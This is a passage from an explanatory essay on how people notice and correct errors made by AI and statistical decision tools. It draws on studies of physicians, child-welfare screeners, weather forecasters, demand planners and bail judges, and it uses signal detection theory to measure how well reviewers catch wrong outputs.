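Part of the boundary isn't stable either. Averaged over all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers a measure for this kind of error:

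error-incoherence = error due to variance / total error

Variance here means how much a model's answers vary around its typical answer. A model can have a lower error rate than its predecessor but higher error-incoherence. Users would then see fewer mistakes but have less chance of anticipating each one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) likewise separates consistency from capability and argues that improving one does not automatically improve the other.

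Models get easy questions wrong more often on the exam than they do in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

### People expect human mistakes

People tend to predict where a language model will fail from what a person would find difficult. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) tested this with maths problems on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict whether it would answer correctly. This mistake could persist even after they had seen many results, and it led some to use the AI too much and others too little. Overuse fell when the researchers made the AI seem less like a person.

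In Humanity's First Exam, how hard people found a question was also a poor guide to whether models would get it right. Four people tried the original question in each family of questions. The models were right 89% of the time on originals that all four people solved, and 93% of the time on those that only three solved. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. They did much better at counting objects and reading text in a picture, where the models were weak. The researchers chose questions that models fail and people mostly pass, so the reversal may be less clear on ordinary questions.

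*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) studied how people use a model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on others. A user who sees a model solve a hard problem may wrongly trust it with one that looks easier. The study found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse than less capable ones on the questions people choose to give them. As with a bad update, greater accuracy is little use if users trust the system on the wrong cases.

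People's judgement is sometimes a useful guide to a model's accuracy. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models tried to predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. They were more accurate on questions that human experts considered less difficult and more feasible to predict. The models' own confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The experts may have succeeded because they were judging how predictable each experiment was, which affects the accuracy of any forecaster, human or machine.

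Asking a model in advance whether it will succeed helps only a little. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks. Most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they wouldn't, but all overestimated their success.

Users may also respond more to the number of errors than to where they occur. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

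| Failures seen, out of 10 | Value of one use at that success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which is a good reason to bid below its full value. But their bids fell by only 6 cents while the value fell by 20 cents. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference. Anthis and colleagues suggest that the two patterns may have been equally clear to participants. People may accept a tool with strange weaknesses if they can see what those weaknesses are.

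### What users can learn about language-based tools

People can learn to predict some of the errors of language-based tools, particularly those with visible signs. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, gave 45 people machine translations of spoken French. For each of 16 passages, participants chose which sentences to send to a professional translator so that a computer could correctly answer a question about the passage. They earned up to 12 points for a correct answer, with fewer points for each sentence they sent, and lost 6 points if they missed an error that led to a wrong answer.

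Participants with intermediate or fluent French improved with practice, while those with only basic French did not and tended to send more sentences to be safe. The groups had only 13 to 18 people each, but the difference makes sense, because someone who can't check a translation against the original has trouble learning from it.

Participants learned most quickly from incomplete or unnatural English and from words that sounded alike or were hard to hear. The hardest pattern to learn was the topic. The system translated passages about sport worse than passages about science, and participants knew that every passage would be about one or the other. "Be careful with sport" is a very simple rule, but they apparently didn't think of it while reading. This result is discouraging for seasonal errors, which also depend on the circumstances of a case and may leave no sign in the output.

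Humanity's First Exam also shows a few error patterns that a user could learn. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. The nine best models got all 16 answers right in 83% to 97% of text-only question families, but in only 64% to 89% of those with pictures. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or missed a changed detail in a familiar question, such as a well-known riddle, and answered the original version. A user who knows this has reason to be careful when a case looks like a textbook example but differs in an important detail.

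These rules cover kinds of questions and can't identify which particular answer is wrong. They can also go out of date without any visible change in the tool. Many models have a setting for how much reasoning they do before they answer. At high effort, Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right in 97.5% of the families of mathematical and rule-following questions, but at low effort in only 55.1%. On questions about images, the share fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. If a hospital or agency lowered the setting to save money, users who had learned to check the tool's reading of pictures but trust its arithmetic would need to check both.

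## Noticing that a particular output is wrong

A user can know what kinds of errors a system makes and still miss the one in front of her. Suppose the shop manager opens her forecast for week 20, the week of last year's festival. To catch the error, she takes four steps:

1. She forms an expectation. This year's festival is in week 22, so she expects ordinary sales of about 100.
2. She compares her expectation with the output. The forecast is 200, and the system advises her to order extra stock.
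3. She looks for the cause of the mismatch. The forecast still includes last year's festival.
4. She decides who is mistaken. That explains the high forecast, so she orders no extra stock. If she had instead found an email moving this year's festival to week 20, the mistake would have been hers.

Someone who skips the first step has nothing to compare with the output. Someone who notices a mismatch can still blame the wrong party.

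### Physicians who received wrong advice

In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?* (2021), Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues studied these steps by asking physicians to think aloud. In the main experiment, 47 novices (26 medical students and 21 physicians in their first year of clinical work) decided whether each of three patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a serious lung disease. For the first patient, they saw only a CT scan. For the other two, they also saw lung measurements that software had predicted from the scan and a line of advice that read "COPD" or "NO COPD".

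The researchers told participants that the advice was 90% accurate, but made it right for one patient and wrong for the other. The scan and measurements always pointed to the correct diagnosis, so everyone had the evidence (a rebutting defeater) to reject the wrong advice.

| | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Scan only | 36 of 47 (77%) |
| Right advice | 38 of 42 (90%) |
| Wrong advice | 24 of 44 (55%) |

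The last two rows leave out participants who did not see the advice. Of the 44 who received wrong advice, 36 had started with the correct diagnosis, so at least 12 of them abandoned that diagnosis. The other eight had started with the same wrong diagnosis as the software, so they had no mismatch to notice.

The physicians might still be better off with the software. If its advice were right 90% of the time, they would diagnose 87% of cases correctly at the same rates, and they would do better than with the scan alone as long as the advice was right more than about 61% of the time. But some of that benefit may come from the lung measurements, which participants did not have for the first patient.

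### Whom to doubt

Jussupow and colleagues distinguish between self-monitoring, in which physicians check their own reasoning, and system-monitoring, in which they check the software's. When the advice contradicted their diagnosis, physicians first compared their general confidence in themselves with their general confidence in the software. They went back to the data only if neither was much stronger.

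| Response to contradictory advice | What the physician checked | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | Nothing | Rejecting right advice |
| Defer to it | Nothing | Accepting wrong advice |
| Justify one's own diagnosis | Own reasoning | Overlooking data that support the advice |
| Look for support for the advice | The software's reasoning | Making the data fit wrong advice |
| Explain the advice away | The software's reasoning | Inventing a fault in right advice |
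| Consider both sides | Both | Taking more time |

One participant correctly suspected COPD until she saw the software's advice. She asked herself how accurate she and the software were, decided that she was no expert, and changed her answer without looking at the data again. Another saw several signs of COPD, but when he read "NO COPD", he considered only that he might be wrong, not the software, and settled on emphysema. Emphysema is lung damage that can be a symptom of COPD, so his new diagnosis accounted for the damage without contradicting the software.

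Other participants rejected wrong advice for bad reasons. One blamed a single number in the table of measurements, and another thought the software had misread a badly rendered picture. The experiment contained no such faults, and participants could have used the same explanations to reject correct advice.

One participant who considered both sides deliberately made her diagnosis before looking at the advice. When she saw that it differed from her diagnosis, she went over the scan again from top to bottom, noted the features that looked less severe than in the previous patient, and concluded that the lung was still not normal.

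Participants' confidence was not a sign of whether their reasons were good or invented. Participants who explained the advice away reported about as much confidence (3.34 on average) as those who considered both sides (3.30). Those who deferred to the software were the least confident (1.81), and many of them wanted to ask a human expert, which the experiment did not allow.

Some participants read the advice first and built their diagnosis around it instead of forming an expectation of their own, so their agreement with the software did not test whether it was right. In a second experiment, 21 other novices saw the advice only after the scan and the measurements. Fewer built a diagnosis on the advice, but more ignored it when it differed from their own, and their accuracy was not significantly different. Guessing first, as Allegheny County's screeners do, may therefore help users notice that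 the software's output differs from their own judgment without helping them work out which is right.

The researchers inferred these patterns from what a small number of people said aloud. They did not test whether teaching physicians to consider both sides would improve their diagnoses.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County's child-welfare screeners received wrong outputs in their real work. After the county introduced its screening tool in August 2016, a technical glitch made database queries return zeros for some of the model's inputs, so a family with a relevant record could appear to have none. The glitch lasted until February 2019, and screeners did not know about it, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022).

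De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with the scores the model gave with the right inputs. They analysed 11,802 referral calls up to December 2017, leaving out those the county had to investigate by law. At the time, the highest-risk calls carried a "mandatory" flag, which only a supervisor could override.

| Calls | Share investigated |
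|---|---|
| Score of 11–15 shown, corrected score higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 shown, corrected score the same or lower | About 30% |
| All calls with a mandatory flag | 66% |
| Calls with a mandatory flag by mistake | 57% |

The first two rows differ, so workers did not simply follow the score on the screen. When a call should have had a flag, they investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

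The results suggest that workers were right to investigate many of these families. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11–15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators do not see the score, so these results are a partly independent check on the workers' decisions.

### Correcting an error without noticing it

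Workers could have produced these results without noticing any wrong scores. They knew little about the model, but they had heard the call and could open the original records. For example, a screener might read in a family's file about several earlier reports of neglect that the glitch had hidden from the model. She would lean towards investigating even if she never looked at the score. The study shows that the errors often didn't mislead workers, but it doesn't show that workers detected them.

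The workers still took some account of the tool. Among calls whose corrected score warranted a flag, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards. But although they compensated for wrong scores for two and a half years, they apparently never traced the errors to a common cause. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the glitch if the screen had shown the model's inputs. A zero displayed for a family with a long record would have given them a reason to distrust the score. The researchers add that workers might instead have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped opening the records.

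The benchmark is also limited, because De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed score with the corrected score, not with the truth about the child. A corrected score can still be wrong, for instance in a custody dispute. The glitch showed only how workers coped when the model had bad inputs and the workers had access to the right ones.

### The 2022 reanalysis

Two years later, the same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, reanalyzed the data in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, using a statistical model that accounted for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. The reanalysis covers 10,946 calls from after the tool's introduction. Only 22% had exactly the right score, while 53% had a score that was too low and 24% had a score that was too high. Many of the errors were small, but 1,958 of the 2,849 calls that should have had a mandatory flag did not have one.

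The finding about low scores held up. The odds that workers would investigate were about 1.7 times as high for a call whose score was too low as for a correctly scored call with the same corrected score (about 1.4 times if the glitch had also removed a flag). This was an overcorrection, since a worker who recognized every error would have investigated both kinds of call equally often.

The likely explanation is that the glitch did not affect families at random. A family with a longer history has more records that a faulty query can turn into zeros, and may also be at higher risk in ways that even the corrected score misses. Once investigated, families whose scores were too low were more likely to receive services or have an old case reopened. Some of the gap between 60% and 30% in the original study may therefore be due to higher risk among these families.

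There is much less evidence on mistaken flags, because the reanalysis found only 41 of them. With that few, a rate of 57% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the difference from 66% could easily be chance. Fogliato and colleagues also compared the wrongly flagged calls with similar calls that had no flag. Workers seemed more likely to investigate the flagged calls, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the study's standard for statistical significance, but the researchers see a hint of automation bias. This is compatible with the original finding, since a wrong flag could influence workers less than a right one and still influence them more than no flag.

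### Scores that are too high

Workers were worse at compensating for scores that were too high than for scores that were too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers treated overly high scores much like correct ones, except among the highest scores. Cheng and Chouldechova, who also accounted for the characteristics of the call, found that workers were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low, but only 4 points less likely when it was too high.

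One alarming record can be enough to show a screener that a low score is wrong, but to reject a high score she has to satisfy herself that there is nothing alarming to find. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may also worry more about missing a child in danger than about an unnecessary investigation.

Whether people miss outputs that are too high or too low may depend on the job. Fogliato and colleagues describe a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of judges in Maryland, who sometimes received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, the judges became more lenient when the recommendation was too low, but tended to discount recommendations that were too high.

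### Does experience help?

De-Arteaga and colleagues thought screeners might have coped well because many had learned to make decisions before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing 11 senior screeners, who had worked before and after the tool was introduced, with 16 junior screeners, who had only worked with it, and 49 temporary ones. For calls without a mandatory flag, too low a score raised the chance of an investigation by 14 percentage points among senior and temporary screeners and 15 among junior ones, compared with correctly scored calls.

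Senior screeners recommended more investigations overall, and junior screeners' decisions followed the displayed score slightly more closely. But all three groups could read the same records, which may have mattered more than years of practice. The comparison covers only the tool's first two years, when new staff still had experienced colleagues, so it can't show what would happen in an office where nobody had ever worked without the tool.

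### Measuring how well people notice errors

Laws and ethical guidelines increasingly require people to oversee AI systems in high-risk settings. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that this oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, including unfair outputs. They propose analysing error detection with signal detection theory, which separates two things that a count of caught errors combines. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily the person reports an error, given how strong the evidence seems to them.

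The theory assumes that every output arouses some degree of suspicion, and that wrong outputs arouse more on average. A reviewer challenges any output that exceeds her personal threshold. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs she challenges, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs she challenges. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), and the threshold, c, are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

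c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell wrong outputs from right ones. A negative c means she challenges outputs readily.

Suppose two reviewers, Ann and Beth, each check 100 outputs, 10 of which are wrong. Ann challenges 70% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the right ones. Beth challenges 90% of the wrong outputs and 50% of the right ones.

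| | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught (of 10) | 7 | 9 |
| Right outputs challenged (of 90) | 18 | 45 |
| Share of challenges that are justified | 28% | 17% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.28 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.64 |

Beth catches more errors than Ann, but only because she challenges more outputs. If Beth raised her threshold until she challenged 20% of the right outputs, as Ann does, she would catch about 67% of the wrong ones, slightly fewer than Ann.

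Accuracy would be a misleading measure here, because someone who approved every output without looking would judge 90 correctly, compared with 79 for Ann and 54 for Beth.

### Where to set the threshold

Beth catches two more errors than Ann but also makes 27 more needless challenges. Her approach is better only if missing an error does more than 13.5 times as much harm as a needless challenge.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a general formula for the best threshold. In simplified form, a reviewer should challenge an output when the evidence she sees is at least this many times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one:

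(share of outputs that are right / share that are wrong) × (cost of a needless challenge / cost of a missed error)

If 10% of outputs are wrong, and accepting a wrong output is as bad as challenging a correct one, the evidence has to be at least 9 times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one to justify a challenge. Knowing about systematic errors helps a user adjust this threshold. If the shop manager knows that half of the forecasts around a festival are wrong, the threshold falls to 1 in those weeks, and much weaker evidence justifies a challenge. She can go back to the higher threshold for the rest of the year.

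A reviewer's own accuracy matters too, because she has to replace any output she rejects. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who receive advice from an AI system and finds that they do best with a neutral threshold when they are about as accurate as the system. When the system is more accurate, they do better by leaning towards accepting its advice.

### What the measure adds to the studies

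Signal detection theory also gives a clearer picture of the physicians. Jussupow and colleagues repeated their study with 12 experienced radiologists, eight of whom saw the advice last. If a diagnosis that contradicts the advice counts as a challenge, the pooled results are:

| | Challenged wrong advice | Challenged right advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 11 of 24 (46%) | 3 of 23 (13%) | 1.0 |
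| First-year physicians | 13 of 20 (65%) | 1 of 19 (5%) | 2.0 |
| Experienced radiologists | 8 of 12 (67%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | 1.4 |

The radiologists caught the largest share of the wrong advice, but they also rejected the largest share of the right advice. Their d′ is about the same as that of the two novice groups combined (1.4), so they may have been more willing to disagree with the software without being better at telling when it was wrong. The samples are too small to be sure, since one more first-year physician rejecting right advice would have lowered that group's d′ from 2.0 to 1.6.

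For Allegheny County's mandatory flags, d′ is much lower, at about 0.2. Workers closed 43% of the wrongly flagged calls without an investigation, and about 34% of the correctly flagged ones. But they may have had good reasons to close some correctly flagged calls, so this is a poor measure of their ability to spot errors.

A system can also change which mistakes people make without changing how many they make. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. People who received its recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present than people who worked alone, but their sensitivity and overall accuracy were not significantly different. Another group received tools for exploring the evidence, without a recommendation.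 They needed about as much evidence as people working alone, but they took 49 seconds per puzzle, compared with 29 for those who received only a recommendation.

Measuring d′ requires knowing which outputs are wrong, and in everyday work often nobody does. Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a similar difficulty with the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of some systems, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* Checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while testing people in the many settings where they oversee AI takes a lot of resources. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer is able to override the system, but finding out whether she does so in the right cases requires giving her outputs with known errors.

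The test also needs enough errors, because with only a few, one miss can change d′ considerably. If a reviewer catches all three errors in a test, her hit rate is 100%, and its z-score is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, which makes her hit rate 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%. If she had missed one error, her corrected hit rate would be 62.5%, and her d′ would be about 0.8 lower.

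## Correcting an output when an error is expected

A user who expects an error can respond in three ways. Suppose a council's software recommends gritting the roads whenever it forecasts a temperature below freezing. Tonight's forecast is 2 °C, so the software recommends keeping the lorries in. The duty manager has noticed that on clear nights the forecast is about 3 degrees too warm.

- She can adjust the number, from 2 °C to −1 °C.
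- She can override the decision and send the lorries out.
- She can seek more information, such as a reading from a sensor in the road.

Adjusting takes the most knowledge, because she needs to know both the direction and the size of the error. To override, she only has to be fairly confident that the forecast is more than 2 degrees too warm. Seeking more information makes sense if she still has time and can't tell whether tonight's forecast has the usual error, perhaps because the cloud may not clear.

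### When an adjustment helps

Let b be the forecast's bias, meaning its average error, and let c be the amount the user subtracts. The average squared error is:

- before the correction: b² + random variation
- after the correction: (b − c)² + random variation

A fixed correction leaves the random variation unchanged, so it helps only if (b − c)² is less than b². Multiplying out the bracket gives c² < 2bc. For a forecast that runs too high, so that b is positive, this means:

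0 < c < 2b

With a bias of 3 degrees, the results are:

| Amount subtracted | Remaining bias | Squared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 |
| 6 | −3 | 9 |
| 7 | −4 | 16 |

If a forecast is 3 units too high, subtracting 4 overcorrects but still removes most of the error, while subtracting 7 leaves the forecast worse than before. A user who corrects for half the bias removes three-quarters of the squared bias.

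Half-corrections are also safer when a user is unsure of the bias. Suppose the bias is 3 degrees and the manager estimates it afresh each night. Her estimates are right on average but typically miss by 3 degrees. If she subtracts the whole estimate, she removes the bias, but her misjudgements add an average squared error of 9, as much as the bias did. If she subtracts half the estimate, the remaining bias and her misjudgements each contribute 1.5², for a total of 4.5.

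### Forecasters against the automated forecast

In the 1970s, American weather forecasters worked with Model Output Statistics, a statistical system that turned the output of physics-based weather models into local forecasts. Snellman (1977), in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, warned that many forecasters had begun to put the automated forecast into words and go home without using their knowledge of meteorology. He called this "meteorological cancer". Forecasters had little incentive to depart from the automated forecast, because managers usually criticised them if they did so and were wrong, but seldom praised them if they were right. Some managers wanted forecasters to work only on the first few hours and leave the rest to the machine. Snellman doubted that people who normally accepted the automated forecast could perform well in a crisis, and compared them to athletes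 who never practise.

By the winter of 1974–75, forecasters in the western United States were barely improving on MOS's forecasts of the chance of rain, although they could see those forecasts when making their own. *The MAN/MOS Program* (MacDonald, 1977) describes how Snellman's division looked for the reason by rescoring the winter's forecasts as if forecasters had been allowed to differ from MOS by only a certain amount. If MOS gave an 80% chance of rain and the forecaster gave 20%, a limit of 50 percentage points would raise her forecast to 30%.

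The forecasts would have scored best with a limit of about 20 points on adjustments to the MOS probabilities. The best limit was up to 30 points for the first 12 hours, up to 20 for the next 12 and 10 for the 12 after that. Forecasters generally adjusted the MOS probabilities in the right direction, but by too much. The adjustment formula applies because the forecasts were scored with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for none). When c is close to 2b, one would expect corrections in the right direction to bring almost no gain.

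In December 1975, the division started a programme to improve the forecasts. It advised forecasters to start from the MOS figure and depart from it substantially only for a very good reason. It taught them about the system's weaknesses, such as its errors when the underlying weather model starts from inaccurate information about the atmosphere. Every week, it sent each of nine offices that office's own forecasts and errors beside those of MOS, and ranked the offices by how much they had improved on MOS.

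That winter, MOS was again about 25% better than a forecast from long-run averages, while the forecasters' improvement over those averages rose from slightly above 25% to nearly 34%. Their improvement over MOS was 18.7% for the first 12 hours, 10.7% for the next 12 and 7.3% for the last 12. When MacDonald applied the limits to the new forecasts, every limit made the overall score worse. The forecasters still departed from MOS, but no longer too far. The San Francisco office improved on MOS the most. Snellman attributed this partly to moving satellite pictures, which MOS did not have.

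The programme also compared forecasts of low cloud, which matters to pilots. Forecasters correctly predicted 28% of cloud ceilings below 1,000 feet, against 11% for MOS. To count as correct, a forecast had to give the right one of three height bands. The forecasters predicted low cloud more often, 1,227 times to 486 for MOS between March and December 1976, but their predictions were about as reliable, with 32% correct against 31% for MOS. The difference in low ceilings caught did not show in overall accuracy, which was about 89.6% for both. A forecaster who never predicted a ceiling below 2,000 feet would have been right 90.4% of the time.

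Snellman had a stake in these results because he was defending the forecaster's job and his division ran the programme. He presents the programme in the published version of his talk as a way to promote the human role. The rain results also compare one winter with earlier ones, and they can't separate the effects of the advice, the feedback and the competition. Still, the forecasts were checked against the actual weather, and forecasters could not expect to improve their Brier scores by stating probabilities they did not believe. The results are therefore better evidence that people can learn to correct a system than forecasters' own accounts of their mental catalogues are.

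Weather models have since become much harder for forecasters to improve on. Stuart, Market and colleagues wrote in *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process* (2006) that the models were improving faster than forecasters' ability to add to them. Forecasters experienced in diagnosing the weather added most when severe or disruptive weather was imminent, and average scores for temperature and rain probably masked this contribution. AI weather models are more accurate still, so the margins by which forecasters beat the models in 1976 are a poor guide to what they can add today, especially in ordinary weather.

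### Planners who adjust sales forecasts

Many companies forecast sales with software that extrapolates from past sales, then have planners adjust the results. This takes a lot of work. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* describes a food manufacturer whose planners adjusted 91% of the software's forecasts, and a pharmaceutical company that spent about 80 hours of managers' time a month on review meetings.

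In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual sales. In three of the companies, planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Planners were much less likely to improve a forecast when they raised it than when they lowered it.

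An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives separate results for the three manufacturers and the retailer:

| | Manufacturers, raised | Manufacturers, lowered | Retailer, raised | Retailer, lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 34% | 28% | 51% | 21% |
| Right direction, not far enough | 34% | 47% | 17% | 46% |
| Right direction, too far | 32% | 25% | 32% | 33% |
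| Median error before | 20.2% | 20.7% | 21.2% | 25.0% |
| Median error after | 17.6% | 15.7% | 43.2% | 20.9% |

The adjustment formula also works for a single forecast, with b as that forecast's error. An adjustment in the wrong direction always makes the forecast worse, one that stops short always improves it, and one that goes too far improves it only if the adjustment is less than twice the error. When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast too far, they stayed within that limit about half the time, while the retailer's planners mostly exceeded it.

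When the manufacturers raised forecasts, the median error fell, but a few of the adjustments were so inaccurate that the mean error rose from 29% to 40%.

Planners probably make a large change only when they have strong evidence for it. When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast, 74% of the larger half of their changes were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half. At the retailer, the figures were 61% and 36%, so planners who raised a forecast slightly would have done better to lower it.

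It might seem to follow that companies should ban small adjustments, but Fildes and colleagues tested this on data they had set aside and found that it brought little or no benefit. Most of the damage came from large upward changes. Halving all adjustments had opposite effects in the two directions:

| Mean error | Software alone | Full adjustment | Half adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 32.3% | 42.5% | 38.1% |
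| Manufacturers, lowered | 52.6% | 29.8% | 49.3% |
| Retailer, raised | 30.3% | 47.7% | 38.5% |
| Retailer, lowered | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% |

Halving planners' adjustments helped where they had tended to adjust too much and hurt where they had tended to adjust too little. A company that knows its planners' habits could therefore correct their adjustments. But planners who expect this may put in less effort, or exaggerate their adjustments to compensate.

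The pattern looks like optimism, since planners expected too much from good news and reacted too little to bad. The review *Forecasting* (2020) also suggests wishful thinking as an explanation. Another reason at the retailer was that planners often confused forecasting demand with deciding how much to stock, and someone who wants to avoid empty shelves has good reason to choose a higher number.

### Promotions and other events

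Planners at most of these companies said they adjusted forecasts mainly because of promotions. Like the festival in the earlier example, an upcoming promotion doesn't appear in past sales. *Demand Forecasting in the Presence of Systematic Events* (2019) explains that simple statistical methods miss it unless promotions and their effects are very regular. After a large promotion, these methods also spread the jump in sales across later forecasts. The planner therefore has an advantage over these methods, but she has to judge how big the effect will be.

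*Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024) cites a 2013 study which found that adjusting forecasts for promotions can improve accuracy, particularly when the statistical model leaves promotions out. It also describes two case studies by Marmier and Cheikhrouhou, who gave forecasters a structured way to estimate the effects of events. The resulting forecasts were more accurate than both unaided adjustments and the statistical forecasts alone.

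The planners in the four companies treated each event as unique instead of comparing it with similar past events, and their software did not reliably show whether earlier adjustments had helped. Three of the four systems had a place for notes, but planners could not use their notes to explain past adjustments.

When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast after a wrong adjustment the month before, they were wrong again 43% of the time. This suggests that wrong adjustments don't usually happen because planners expect a rise in sales that arrives a month late. If they did, a second mistake should rarely follow the first.

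Later evidence on adjusting forecasts is no more favourable. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved bias and accuracy for only just over half of the products, though results varied between datasets. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026), a language model revises forecasts in place of the planner and has to support each revision with evidence. This would at least leave a record of the reasons, which the four companies lacked.

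### Why a reasonable doubt can make a bad override

A user can adjust a numerical output slightly, but overriding a yes-or-no output reverses it completely. If a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally bad, overriding improves decisions only when more than half of the overridden outputs are wrong.

This standard is hard to meet when the system is usually right, but a suspicion too weak to justify an override can still justify a closer look. Ann, the reviewer in the earlier example, would make 90 correct decisions by accepting every output and only 79 by overriding all 25 outputs she challenged. If she instead looked into those 25 and always found the right answer, she would make 97 correct decisions.

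### Bail judges

In the United States, bail judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Many receive a recommendation from an algorithm that estimates the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court or be arrested for a new crime. Judges often override these recommendations.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured whether this helped in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region. The comparison was difficult for two reasons:

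1. A judge who releases more people will see more misconduct even if she predicts it well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had released the 70% with the lowest scores.
2. Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers used the differences between judges to estimate the missing outcomes.

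On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm also generally reduced the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same risk of misconduct.

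The better judges seem to have differed from the others mainly in how they used information the algorithm did not have. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) gives defendants' mental health, addictions and financial resources as examples from the bail study. The better judges did not have more experience, and they overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

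To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' release decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed the algorithm's imitation of them, which suggests they used something helpful outside the records. The other judges did worse than their imitation, so whatever they added to the recorded facts was mostly noise.

Some of that noise came from vivid events. Soon after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain unrelated defendants whose records suggested a low risk, although the actual risk had not detectably changed. The better judges largely ignored the event. An unusual event can therefore be a good reason to distrust an output, but only if it affects the case at hand.

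One-sided feedback, like that of recruiters, may keep the weaker judges from improving, since they hear about arrests after release but not about needless detentions. (Angelova and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they call their evidence on the judges' behaviour suggestive.)

The results also depend on what judges are supposed to consider. The law in this city allows them to take into account only the risk of misconduct, so releasing a risky defendant to keep him from losing his job counts as a mistake. Someone with a broader view of the purpose of bail might not see that override as a mistake.

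Other studies of overrides, cited by Angelova and colleagues, have mixed results. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who often overrode a hiring algorithm hired worse employees. Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more.

### A randomised trial in child protection

Grimon and Mills tested a risk score in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. Like Allegheny's tool, it ranked children from 1 to 20 by their chance of removal from home within two years. Teams of about six workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. They could see the score for only a random half of households. The trial covered 4,681 children.

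Workers knew that the score summarised the family's history and left out the current allegation. Before the trial, they had practised on examples in which the score alone would mislead them. One was a clear allegation of sexual abuse against a family with no history. State law required workers to investigate such an allegation whatever the score.

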